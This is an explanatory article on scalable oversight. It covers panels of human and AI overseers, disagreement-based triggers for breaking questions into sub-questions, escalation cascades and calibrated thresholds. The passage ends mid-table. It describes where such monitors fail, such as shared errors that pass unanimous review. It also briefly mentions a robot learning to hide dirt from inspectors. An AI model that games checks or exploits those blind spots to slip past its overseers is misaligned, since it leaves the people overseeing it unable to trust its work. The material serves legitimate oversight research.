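# Using disagreement among overseers to decide which questions to break down

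## Overseeing AI answers with panels and with sub-questions

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that studies how to judge the work of AI systems when the people responsible could not reliably judge it unaided. An overseer is any person or AI model that judges an AI system's output, such as an engineer reading a program or a second model grading the first one's answers. The overseer answers an oversight question, such as "is this proof correct?", with a verdict. Developers train models on these verdicts, so mistakes in judging can lead to persistent faults in a model's behaviour. Organisations also rely on verdicts when they decide whether to use a piece of AI work.

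The literature defines scalable oversight in two ways. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early source of the term, attributes the problem to overseers' limited time. For example, a cleaning robot should satisfy a user who spends a few hours inspecting the office. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the trainer relies on quicker signals such as visible dirt on the floor, and the robot may learn to hide the dirt. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, attribute the problem to overseers' limited ability and define it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

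An overseer may be unable to evaluate an answer because there is too much to check or because the material is too technical. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of a question about a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky and an answer that runs to a hundred pages. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists technical subjects such as machine code and corporate networks among the things people struggle to evaluate. It also includes cases where the consequences arrive late, such as the release of a new gene into an ecosystem.

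Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to follow. They looked at code changes in the public software projects of 224 organisations. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on changes without. The share of changes without such traces that got some human review stayed near 80%. The drop in comments suggests that reviewers paid less attention to each line, though cleaner code or better automatic checks could explain part of it.

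AI companies have also begun to use AI models as reviewers. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, which its engineers had let through, and found that it would have caught roughly a third of them.

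### Judgement per hour

People could do much of this oversight themselves, given enough time. The Alignment Forum post *scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative* argues that researchers focus too much on AI actions so subtle that no human could ever understand them. On this view, the more central case is a stream of actions that a person could understand after a long investigation, but without the resources to investigate each one that thoroughly. An organisation has to set an oversight budget for each action, far below the budget of the whole project, and the size of that budget determines how subtle a fault its overseers can find. A good technique lets overseers judge better in the same number of hours, or equally well in fewer. Delay matters too, since an AI agent may sit idle while it waits for someone to approve a risky step.

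One experiment by Bowman and colleagues fits this picture well. Participants took QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test built on long passages, under a time limit, so they lacked time as much as skill. On this test and a second one, MMLU, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided.

The post acknowledges that the distinction disappears for some actions, because checking them would take more resources than the project has. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey, is more pessimistic. It separates mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care, which it considers tractable, from a more basic problem, which is that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. How much of the oversight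 that matters falls into this second group is an open question. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for a good deal of it. They argue that supervision gets harder as the gap between a system's abilities and its overseer's grows, especially at machine scale and speed, so they would use AI alongside human overseers for sufficiently powerful systems.

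### More judges, or smaller questions

A panel is two or more overseers who independently answer the same oversight question. A panel gives a split verdict when at least one overseer's answer differs from the others'.

A second overseer is useful to the extent that its mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose two overseers each get one yes-or-no question in ten wrong, independently of each other. Out of a hundred questions, on average, both are right on 81, both are wrong on one, and they disagree on the other 18. Accepting the verdicts they agree on and rechecking the other 18 cuts the error rate among accepted answers from 10% to a little over 1%. If the two always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the error rate stays at 10% for twice the cost. Panels are therefore well suited to catching slips, since two tired reviewers will seldom skip the same line. They help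 less when the reviewers don't understand the subject well enough, because both may well accept the same plausible but wrong argument.

Decomposition keeps the same number of judges but replaces an oversight question with sub-questions, whose answers someone then combines to answer the original. According to the review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), most proposals for scalable oversight rely on this idea, explicitly or implicitly.

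Factored cognition is the most general of the methods that use sub-questions. The research non-profit Ought named it and, in *Factored Cognition*, defines it as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small, mostly independent ones.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a training method based on sub-questions. A person breaks a question into sub-questions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round.

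Leike and colleagues introduced recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants trained on smaller evaluation tasks help a person with a larger one. To judge a fantasy novel, for instance, the person might rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Each system attacks the other's weakest point, so the judge has to follow only one of the many relevant lines of argument.

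All four methods are better developed in theory than in practice. When Christiano and colleagues tested amplification, they used a hand-written algorithm to split the questions in five toy problems, so their results don't show whether people can split real questions well. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews debate, recursive reward modelling and a method that grades a model's intermediate reasoning steps, and calls it premature to rank the three for AI agents in production. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

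### The loop

Iterated amplification, as its inventors set it up, spends the same effort everywhere: the person asks a fixed number of sub-questions about each question, easy or hard. A panel offers a way to be choosier. Its split verdicts mark out questions that may need more work, and the overseers' reasons hint at where to cut. The proposal is to accept the verdicts on which overseers agree and to decompose the questions on which they do not. It has six steps:

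1. Collect verdicts from overseers who have not seen one another's answers.
2. Measure how far the verdicts disagree, and apply a trigger, the rule that decides whether to accept the question as judged or send it for further work.
3. Diagnose the cause of the disagreement.
4. Split the question into sub-questions aimed at that cause.
5. Answer the sub-questions, using the same overseers, different ones, or a direct test.
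6. Recombine the answers into a verdict on the original question.

A sub-question can divide the panel in its turn, and then it goes back to the first step.

Suppose an AI agent has rewritten the part of a payment service that retries failed charges. The company asks a panel of engineers and AI reviewers whether the change is safe to deploy, and they disagree. Because customers' money is at stake, the company has decided to look into any disagreement, so someone reads the overseers' reasons. The cause might be a simple oversight, such as a reviewer who never opened one of the files. Or the overseers might mean different things by "safe", such as free of security holes or unlikely to cause an outage. In this case they disagree about a fact. The doubters think a retry after a slow reply could charge a customer twice, and the others have assumed that it could not.

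That assumption is the crux, meaning the disputed point that the larger disagreement depends on, and it largely determines the sub-questions. Does the new code resend a charge when the first reply comes late? Does the payment provider recognise the repeat and ignore it? An engineer can answer the first by running the code against a simulated delay and the second by sending a duplicate to the provider's test system, without judging the change as a whole. If the code resends the charge and the provider does not ignore repeats, the change is unsafe. Otherwise, the doubters' objection fails.

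But the company asked about safety in general, and the sub-questions covered only double charges. Leike and colleagues insist that the parts of a decomposed evaluation must together cover every aspect, because a model in training may push any unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction. A panel that has spent its time arguing about retries may never ask whether the new code writes card numbers to a log. Sub-answers are also harder to combine when they rest on the same assumptions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that existing protocols such as debate and recursive reward modelling have a good way to combine such evidence.

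### What else to do with a split verdict

Escalation means sending a question on for more work of any kind, and decomposition is only one form of it. The simplest alternative is to take a majority vote without escalating. This requires no further work, but in the payment example it ignores the doubters' reason. The company could instead add more judges, which helps if the first verdicts contained careless slips but helps much less if the new judges make the same assumption about retries. It could also call in an expert on payment systems. That is probably the best choice when an expert exists and has time, but the volume of AI output makes expert time scarce. A developer collecting verdicts as training data could also discard the item, but the model would then learn little from the cases that divide people. For a company deciding whether to approve a release, discarding the item means rejecting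 the change.

The company could also decompose every question, without a trigger. This is the most expensive option per question, but it rechecks verdicts on which the whole panel agreed, including the wrong ones. Its expense is the main argument for a trigger, but that argument weakens if the panel splits on most questions, because the company then pays for the panel and for nearly all the decomposition as well. A fair comparison between any of these options holds the overseers' hours constant, since an hour spent finding the right sub-questions could have gone to another opinion or to some of an expert's time.

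### Agreement and accuracy

The loop depends on inter-rater agreement, the extent to which overseers give the same verdicts. Here are two imaginary overseers' verdicts on five code changes, alongside the correct verdicts.

| Code change | Overseer A | Overseer B | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | safe | safe | unsafe |
| 4 | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
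| 5 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

The two overseers agree on four of the five changes, or 80%. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since both say "safe" more often than not. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard way to correct for chance, is 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. Here D<sub>o</sub> is 0.20. Seven of the ten verdicts are "safe" and three are "unsafe", so two verdicts drawn at random differ with a probability of about 0.47, which is D<sub>e</sub>. Alpha is therefore about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

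That calculation did not use the last column. Overseer A is right about three changes and overseer B about four. A trigger that fires whenever the overseers disagree would correctly send change 4 for further work, but it would let change 3 through because both overseers give the same wrong answer. If B had copied A, alpha would have risen to 1 and B's accuracy would have fallen to three in five.

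High agreement among overseers is good evidence of accuracy when they can find out that they are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as in proving a mathematical result, and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree. They say human judgement is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks, and give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves were supposed to travel. Physicists widely accepted the aether in the nineteenth century, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. A panel of physicists asked in 1880 whether the aether existed would very likely have agreed that it did, so a rule that breaks down questions only when overseers disagree would not have broken that question down.

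## Measuring disagreement and deciding when it triggers decomposition

A trigger turns the panel's verdicts on a question into a score and compares that score with a threshold. With two reviewers and a yes-or-no question, there is little to design because the reviewers either agree or disagree. But if the company with the payment service asks five reviewers, it has to decide whether a four-to-one vote for "safe" is enough to deploy the change. A strict threshold accepts only unanimous verdicts, which usually means fewer mistakes among the accepted answers but more questions to decompose. A trigger's coverage is the share of questions it accepts.

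An organisation can also set a fixed budget for decomposition and use it on the questions its overseers dispute most. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), five AI judges apply each criterion of a grading rubric to a set of answers, and an editor model rewrites the criteria they disagree on most often, up to five per rubric. A fixed budget makes costs predictable, but once it runs out, the remaining disputed questions are not broken down.

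The score and the threshold don't determine what happens to the questions that fail. *Judging the Judges* (2026) removes an answer from a model's training data when AI judges disagree strongly about it, and nobody looks at it again. Most of the triggers that researchers have measured send the question to another judge. None of the experiments below decomposes only the contested questions, so they show how well a trigger picks out questions but not what decomposing them would achieve.

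### Turning verdicts into a score

The simplest score is the share of the panel that gives the most common answer, which is 0.8 when four out of five agree. A common alternative is entropy, −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>, where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of votes for answer i. Entropy is 0 for a unanimous panel and 1 for an even split between two answers. A four-to-one vote gives 0.72, and a three-to-two vote gives 0.97. On yes-or-no questions, both scores rank questions in the same order, so the choice between them makes no practical difference.

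The choice can matter when more answers are possible. Suppose five judges each calculate the size of a refund, and three of them get $40. If the other two both get $35, the entropy is 0.97. If one gets $35 and the other $52, the entropy is 1.37, although the majority is the same size. Entropy treats the scattered votes as the more contested case. That ranking may be backwards for deciding what to decompose, because two judges who independently reach the same rival answer are better evidence of a real alternative than two who make unrelated mistakes.

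Instead of assembling a panel, one can more cheaply ask one model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured how far this falls short of a real panel by looking at the correlation between errors, which is 1 when two sets of answers are wrong on exactly the same questions. The correlation averaged 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family, and 0.47 for models from different families.

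On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems in Liu's test set, agreement among repeated samples from one model was a better guide to whether an answer was right than agreement among a panel of different models. Liu measured this by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The mixed panels' AUROC was 0.10 to 0.13 lower, although their answers were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate than those from equally large sets of samples from one model. A developer with only one model can therefore use disagreement among repeated samples as a usable trigger for decomposition, though more of the model's answers will be wrong to begin with.

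The score that takes the least computation comes from a single answer. A developer can read the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, or ask the model how confident it is. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested both methods on AI judges that picked the better of two responses, and checked whether confidence predicted agreement with human annotators. On AlpacaEval, a test of general-purpose assistants, GPT-4-turbo's probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.64 and its stated confidence reached 0.55. For the smaller Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.46 and 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

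Jung and colleagues did better with a method they call simulated annotators. They prompted the judge five times, each time with five examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This raised the AUROC to 0.72 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.63 for Mistral-7B. As a control, they replaced the people's preferences with random ones, and GPT-4-turbo still reached 0.71. Most of its gain therefore seems to have come from asking the question in five different ways rather than from imitating particular people.

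The gain also depends on the model and the task. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested Llama3-70B on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. Simulated annotators reached 0.74, and the model's plain probabilities reached 0.75.

### How often two judges disagree

Suppose two judges answer the same yes-or-no questions. Judge 1 is wrong on a share e<sub>1</sub> of them, judge 2 is wrong on a share e<sub>2</sub>, and both are wrong on a share b. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer, so the judges disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Judge 1 is wrong alone on e<sub>1</sub> − b of the questions and judge 2 is wrong alone on e<sub>2</sub> − b. The disagreement rate d is the sum:

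d = e<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>2</sub> − 2b

An organisation can measure d without knowing the right answers, but not b. Rearranging the formula shows that the judges' average error rate is d/2 + b, so it must be at least half the disagreement rate. If two judges disagree on 30% of questions, for example, they are wrong at least 15% of the time on average. The disagreement rate gives no useful maximum for the error rate, because judges with the same faults seldom disagree.

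If two judges each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 100 that both get wrong, they disagree on 200 + 200 − 2 × 100 = 200 questions. They agree on the other 800, correctly on 700 and wrongly on 100, and a trigger based on disagreement accepts all 800. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only 40 questions and disagree on 320. An overlap of 100 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.38. Liu found a higher correlation, 0.47, between models from different families, so the example is not especially pessimistic.

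Suppose that decomposition gives the right answer 90% of the time. Decomposing only the 200 contested questions leaves 20 errors among them, plus the 100 shared errors, for a total of 120. A single judge would have made 200. Decomposing all 1,000 questions leaves 100 errors, so the 800 extra decompositions reduce the total by only 20. They correct 90 of the 100 shared errors but introduce 70 new ones among the 700 questions that the panel had answered correctly.

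The 90% figure may be too high for contested questions, which are likely to be harder than average. If decomposition gets only 75% of them right, 50 errors remain among them and 150 in total.

| Policy | Accuracy on contested questions | Errors | Decompositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, no decomposition | – | 200 | 0 |
| Decompose split verdicts | 90% | 120 | 200 |
| Decompose everything | 90% | 100 | 1,000 |
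| Decompose split verdicts | 75% | 150 | 200 |
| Decompose everything | 75% (90% on the rest) | 130 | 1,000 |

At 50% the benefit disappears. When the two judges split on a yes-or-no question, one of them is always right, and since these two are equally reliable, picking one at random would also be right half the time.

The table leaves out the cost of the panel's 2,000 verdicts. If one decomposition costs as much as c verdicts, the triggered policy costs as much as 2,000 + 200c verdicts, and decomposing everything costs as much as 1,000c. The trigger saves money only if c is more than 2.5, or more than 5 for a panel that splits on 60% of questions.

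The trigger works better on questions with more than two possible answers, because two judges can both be wrong and still disagree. If s is the share of questions on which they give the same wrong answer, the disagreement rate becomes e<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>2</sub> − b − s, and only the errors in s go unnoticed. An organisation can use this by asking reviewers for something specific, such as the largest amount a customer could be overcharged, before asking them whether the code is safe.

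### Calling in more judges

Liu measured how often disagreement between two AI models triggers the use of a larger panel. The two models answered each problem independently. If they agreed, their answer stood, and if they disagreed, Liu added two more models and took the most common answer of the four. This arrangement is an agreement-gated cascade. The tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, through the harder MATH-500 and the AIME competitions to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

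| Test | Questions escalated | Accuracy of two models | Accuracy of cascade | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3% | 96.1% | 97.3% | 2.07 |
| MATH-500 | 11% | 92.0% | 95.6% | 2.22 |
| AIME 2024 | 60% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 3.20 |
| AIME 2025 | 63% | 23.3% | 43.3% | 3.27 |
| GPQA | 70% | 31.3% | 36.9% | 3.40 |

On every test, the cascade was as accurate as asking all four models every time. It also compared well with a majority vote over repeated samples from a single model, which got only 36.7% on AIME 2024 with the same average number of calls. The escalation rate rose with difficulty without anyone having to label the hard problems beforehand. The rate also depends on the panel, and stronger models would probably disagree less often on the same tests.

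The extra models added 30 points on AIME 2024 but less than six on GPQA, where the trigger fired on 70% of the questions and most of the answers were still wrong. The trigger had found questions that needed more work, but asking two more models was the wrong kind of work. Researchers would have to show that decomposition helps on questions like these, and Liu did not try it.

Liu's results for the full four-model panel also show the effect of changing the threshold. On MATH-500, the panel was unanimous on 85% of problems and right on 99.5% of those. Also accepting answers with three of four votes raised coverage to 94% and lowered accuracy to 98.5%. On GPQA, even unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time, and they covered just 13% of the questions. A stricter voting threshold could not have removed those errors, because unanimity is the strictest possible.

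Liu's models solved each problem themselves without seeing anyone else's solution, whereas overseers usually read an answer that an AI system has already produced. Overseers might therefore disagree less often than Liu's models did at the same level of difficulty, because a persuasive mistake in the answer could convince all of them.

### Choosing a threshold with human verdicts

A threshold of "unanimous" or "three out of four" is easy to state, but it doesn't tell an organisation how many mistakes it will accept. Jung and colleagues set the threshold from data instead. The user chooses α, the tolerable rate of disagreement with humans, and δ, the tolerable risk that the calibration itself goes wrong. The aim is a threshold λ for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

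P(judge agrees with humans | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

The method needs about 500 examples with human verdicts. It starts from a very high threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step it counts how often the accepted verdicts differ from the human ones and calculates how high the true rate could plausibly be, given the sample size. It stops before this pessimistic estimate rises above α. Suppose α and δ are both 10% and the current threshold accepts 200 examples. Twelve disagreements would pass, but sixteen would be too many, even though 16 out of 200 is only 8%, because a true rate above 10% could easily produce a count that low.

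Jung and colleagues combined this with a cascade that started with Mistral-7B and moved to GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, when confidence was too low. They repeated the procedure on 1,000 random divisions of the data. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, they aimed for 90% agreement with humans. The cascade reached that target in 90.8% of runs, consistent with the guarantee set by δ, and gave a verdict on 55.7% of the comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, it succeeded in 91.0% of runs and gave a verdict on 63.2% of the comparisons. When the researchers set the threshold for GPT-4 alone using the raw disagreement rate instead of the pessimistic estimate, it reached the TL;DR target in only 47.5% of runs.

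People also agreed less on the comparisons where the cascade gave no verdict. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each comparison in a set from Chatbot Arena. On average, 90.2% of people sided with the majority where the cascade gave a verdict and 81.5% where it did not. So a score based only on AI judges can reflect some human disagreement. The loop would start by decomposing the comparisons left without a verdict, which were nearly half of those in TL;DR.

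The guarantee is only about agreement with people, which seriously limits its use for scalable oversight. If people cannot judge a kind of question reliably, calibrating the trigger on 500 of their verdicts will fit it to their mistakes. An organisation could instead use questions whose answers it has established some other way, such as questions about old code whose bugs have since been found, as long as new questions resemble the old ones.

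Later work found that the guarantee is also less reliable than it appears. The step-by-step search assumes that disagreement with humans falls as confidence rises, and Jin and colleagues found data on which it doesn't. They replaced simulated annotators with a small neural network trained to rank verdicts by how likely humans were to agree. They set a target of 85% agreement and δ again at 10%, so the guarantee promised that at least 90% of runs would meet the target. Their best cascade met this target in 94.8% of runs on AlpacaEval and 92.7% on Chatbot Arena, but only 79.2% on TL;DR and 51.6% on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Simulated annotators did worse on all four datasets, with 46.9% on HH-RLHF.

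Confidence also becomes less informative when a judge has more options to choose from, because the model divides its probability among all of them. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked judges to pick the best of several candidates. With a single threshold, one judge's success rate on TL;DR fell from 82% with five candidates to 50% with twenty. Splitting the choice into two stages raised it above 90%. The judge first drew up a shortlist that very probably contained the humans' favourite, then either picked a winner from it or declined. This is a small decomposition, since it turns one hard question into two easier ones. But Li and colleagues applied it to every item, and used disagreement only to decide when to decline or pass the item to a stronger model.

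### Whether the next judge knows better

Escalation is worthwhile only if the next judge corrects the previous one's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with decision models, which are cheap classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They collected 5,003 judgements on nine sets of material, such as chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot conversations, all with human verdicts for comparison. A decision model called Jev judged each item first, and a language model took over when Jev's confidence was low.

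Jev's confidence was a reasonable trigger. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, it separated right from wrong verdicts with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70. But cascades that began with Jev and fell back on the vendors' cheaper language models never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers. Such a cascade can be more accurate than the language model alone only by keeping Jev's correct verdicts where the language model would have been wrong. These cases were rare because the two kinds of judge tended to make the same mistakes. The cascades were much better at saving money. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half the cost.

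People and AI models seem to be a better combination, at least in fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used an AI rater to check 1,918 sentences written by the Gemini models. The rater checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. When that share was 0.62 or less, the sentence went to human raters.

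The AI rater was right on 87.7% of all sentences, and the majority vote of the human raters on 80.6%. The trigger sent 280 sentences to the humans. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the humans 71.3%, so using the humans' answers for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the human raters could also see the web searches and quotations that the AI had gathered, but not its conclusions. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave the highest accuracy on the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

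These figures also imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that the trigger never sent to a human. Those made up more than half of the roughly 205 errors left in the combined verdicts. When the humans had the gathered evidence, they made only about 43 errors on their share, so the same 125 made up three-quarters of the total. Further improvements on the escalated sentences would have helped less and less, as in the example of the 1,000 questions, where the shared errors remain no matter how good the decomposition is.

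This experiment also used decomposition, but before disagreement was measured rather than in response to it. The AI rater split every sentence into separate factual claims and looked for evidence on each before giving a verdict, so the disagreement among its 50 runs was what remained after decomposition. It is unknown whether splitting the 280 difficult sentences further would have helped.

### Disputed comments and costly mistakes

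All these triggers treat disagreement as a sign that a verdict may be wrong. In content moderation the connection is looser, because people may disagree about a comment for good reasons. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) asked whether the same score could identify both the comments people dispute and the decisions where a mistake would be serious.

Yadav used Civil Comments, a public dataset that records what share of human raters called each comment toxic. Disagreement is greatest when that share is one half. The study covered 142,658 comments, with extra ones from the contested middle, and the task was to find the quarter on which raters disagreed most. A commercial decision model judged each comment for about $0.000025. One call contained ten yes-or-no questions, and the model returned a probability for each:

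- whether the comment was toxic
- whether it contained each of six things that the dataset also records: severe toxicity, obscenity, a threat, an insult, an attack on someone's identity, or sexual content
- whether it was sarcastic, used coded language, or targeted a person

Yadav compared two scores from these answers. The model's native confidence was how far its probability on the main question was from 50%. The "spread" was the average entropy of its answers to the six questions about kinds of toxicity, so despite its name, it measures how uncertain the answers are, not how much they differ from one another. For example, three confident yeses and three confident noes give a low spread, while six answers near 50% give a high one.

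Native confidence was no better than chance at identifying disputed comments, with an AUROC of 0.46, while the spread reached 0.75. One comment thanked somebody for demonstrating their lack of a functioning brain. The model gave a 96% probability that it was toxic, but only 59% of the human raters thought so. The spread was high because the model was much less confident about which kind of toxicity the comment contained. Asking the main question again would not have revealed the dispute, because the model's answers hardly changed when Yadav repeated the questions.

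The choice of sub-questions mattered a great deal. The spread of answers to the three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets had an AUROC of only 0.52, although these questions seem well suited to finding comments that divide people. Yadav checked whether the small number of questions was responsible by trying all 20 ways of choosing three of the six toxicity questions. Every set did better than the first three questions, with an average AUROC of 0.72, and even a single toxicity question averaged 0.66. The likely explanation is that raters disagreed about whether a comment was bad enough to count as an insult or a threat, which the toxicity questions asked about directly.

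Yadav assigned a penalty of 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one and 0.5 for sending a comment to a human moderator. Yadav then ranked the comments for escalation by each score and measured the average penalty over all possible amounts of escalation. The average was 0.504 for native confidence. For the spread, which was the best score at finding disputes, it was 0.542, hardly better than the 0.546 for random escalation.

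This follows from the prices. If half the raters call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as the cost of a moderator, so escalation saves nothing. If only one rater in six calls it toxic, leaving it up and removing it both have an expected cost of about 0.83, so escalation saves about 0.33. The comments most worth escalating were therefore ones on which raters largely agreed.

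Native confidence did well here partly by luck. The model overestimated toxicity so much that when its estimate was 50%, the corrected figure was about 24%, which happens to be close to one in six. Its least confident answers were therefore near the point where escalation is worthwhile. When Yadav corrected the probabilities first and then escalated the comments nearest to 50%, this did worse than random, at 0.554. Native confidence beat the spread in 12 of 15 combinations of error penalties. It lost in the three where a missed toxic comment was penalized only twice as heavily as a wrongful removal.

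The spread did not generalise well. On 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset, its AUROC for finding disputes fell to 0.52, perhaps because the six questions no longer matched what people disagreed about. On a sample of 435 comments that several models judged, the spread beat native confidence by only 0.05 for the decision model and 0.08 for a general language model. For specialist toxicity classifiers, native confidence was better. The ratings also cannot show whether people disagreed because a comment was borderline or because some misread it.

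The experiment reverses the loop by asking the sub-questions first and using them to reveal the dispute. That only makes sense when asking extra questions takes almost no additional resources, as it did with this model. Even then, whoever writes the sub-questions has to know beforehand what people are likely to disagree about. Yadav did not test whether the answers improved decisions about the comments.

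To avoid costly mistakes, Yadav recommends ignoring disagreement and escalating based on expected cost, if the available probabilities are trustworthy. Suppose every reviewer of the payment service puts the chance of a serious bug at 5%. A bug would cost $200,000, rejecting a good change would cost $20,000, and a thorough check costs $2,000. The expected cost is $10,000 for deploying and $19,000 for rejecting, so a check that settles the matter is well worth $2,000, even though the reviewers agree.

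## Why overseers disagree and which disagreements sub-questions can settle

A trigger identifies a disputed question but not the reason for the dispute. Suppose two of the five reviewers of the payment service vote "unsafe". They may have misread a line of code, may remember an outage that the others never heard about, or may tolerate less risk. The vote is three to two in each case, but decomposition is the right response to only some of these causes.

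Most of the evidence about these causes comes from data annotation, where several people label the same item, such as a comment that may be toxic, and developers use the labels to train or test models. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, trace disagreement to three sources: the item, the worker, and the set of labels on offer. An unclear sentence, a careless worker and two overlapping labels can all produce the same scattered answers. To tell them apart, CrowdTruth gives each item, worker and label a quality score from 0 to 1. Leaving out the weights for labels, an item's score is

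Σ w<sub>i</sub>w<sub>j</sub>s<sub>ij</sub> / Σ w<sub>i</sub>w<sub>j</sub>,

where s<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between the answers of workers i and j, w is a worker's own quality score, and the sums run over all pairs of workers. Workers in turn score highly if they agree with others, especially on clear items. Because each score depends on the others, the program sets them all to 1 and recalculates until they stop changing. A worker who dissents on a confusing item therefore loses little, and a careless worker does little to make a clear item look confusing.

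The method has a weakness as a tool for oversight because it measures a worker's quality by agreement with other workers. An expert who keeps noticing a flaw that everyone else misses would get a low score, so the expert's objections would count for less.

### Six causes of a split verdict

Dividing the causes of disagreement more finely helps a panel of overseers, because each cause calls for a different next step. The examples all concern the payment service.

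| Cause | Example | Remedy | Does decomposition help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A reviewer skips one of the changed files | Point it out | Rarely needed |
| Missing information | Nobody knows how many customers still use the old app | Find out | Only to identify the missing fact |
| Ambiguous question | "Safe" means secure to one reviewer and reliable to another | Reword the question | Yes, if each reading becomes a question |
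| Different strictness | The rules require a clear error message, and one reviewer accepts a vague one | Agree on how to apply the rule, using examples | Partly |
| Different values | One reviewer would delay the release to prevent any double charge, and another would accept a few refunds | Let the person responsible decide | Only to separate the facts from the choice |
| Error in a long chain of reasoning | Two reviewers trace a charge through 30 steps and reach different results | Find the step where they part | Yes |

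A dispute can have several of these causes, and removing one may expose another. For example, once the reviewers learn how many customers use the old app, they may find that they disagree about how many failed payments are acceptable.

### Slips and missing information

Slips are the easiest cause of disagreement to fix, because people usually recognise their own slip when somebody points it out. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) paired crowd workers who had given different answers and let them argue in a live chat. When the task was to decide whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a particular place, discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for an earlier system that showed each worker a single prepared counterargument. In a word-association game with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Without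 anyone having to write sub-questions, the workers caught each other's oversights and quoted the rules, which the researchers had given short names to make them easy to cite.

Telling people to look again seems to be less effective. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) used a similar task and found that accuracy improved only when workers discussed the case. Reconsidering made no detectable difference, whether workers did it alone or after seeing how the others had voted. Those two conditions had only 24 and 26 participants, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

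Discussion cannot supply a fact that nobody in the group has. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked at how often missing facts divide experts. HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating medical AI, includes doctors' verdicts on whether a chatbot's reply meets a given criterion. At least two doctors judged each of 29,511 cases, and they disagreed on 22.5%. A separate group of doctors had already recorded what kind of uncertainty was present in some of the conversations.

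| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share on which doctors disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 2,376 | 13.4% |
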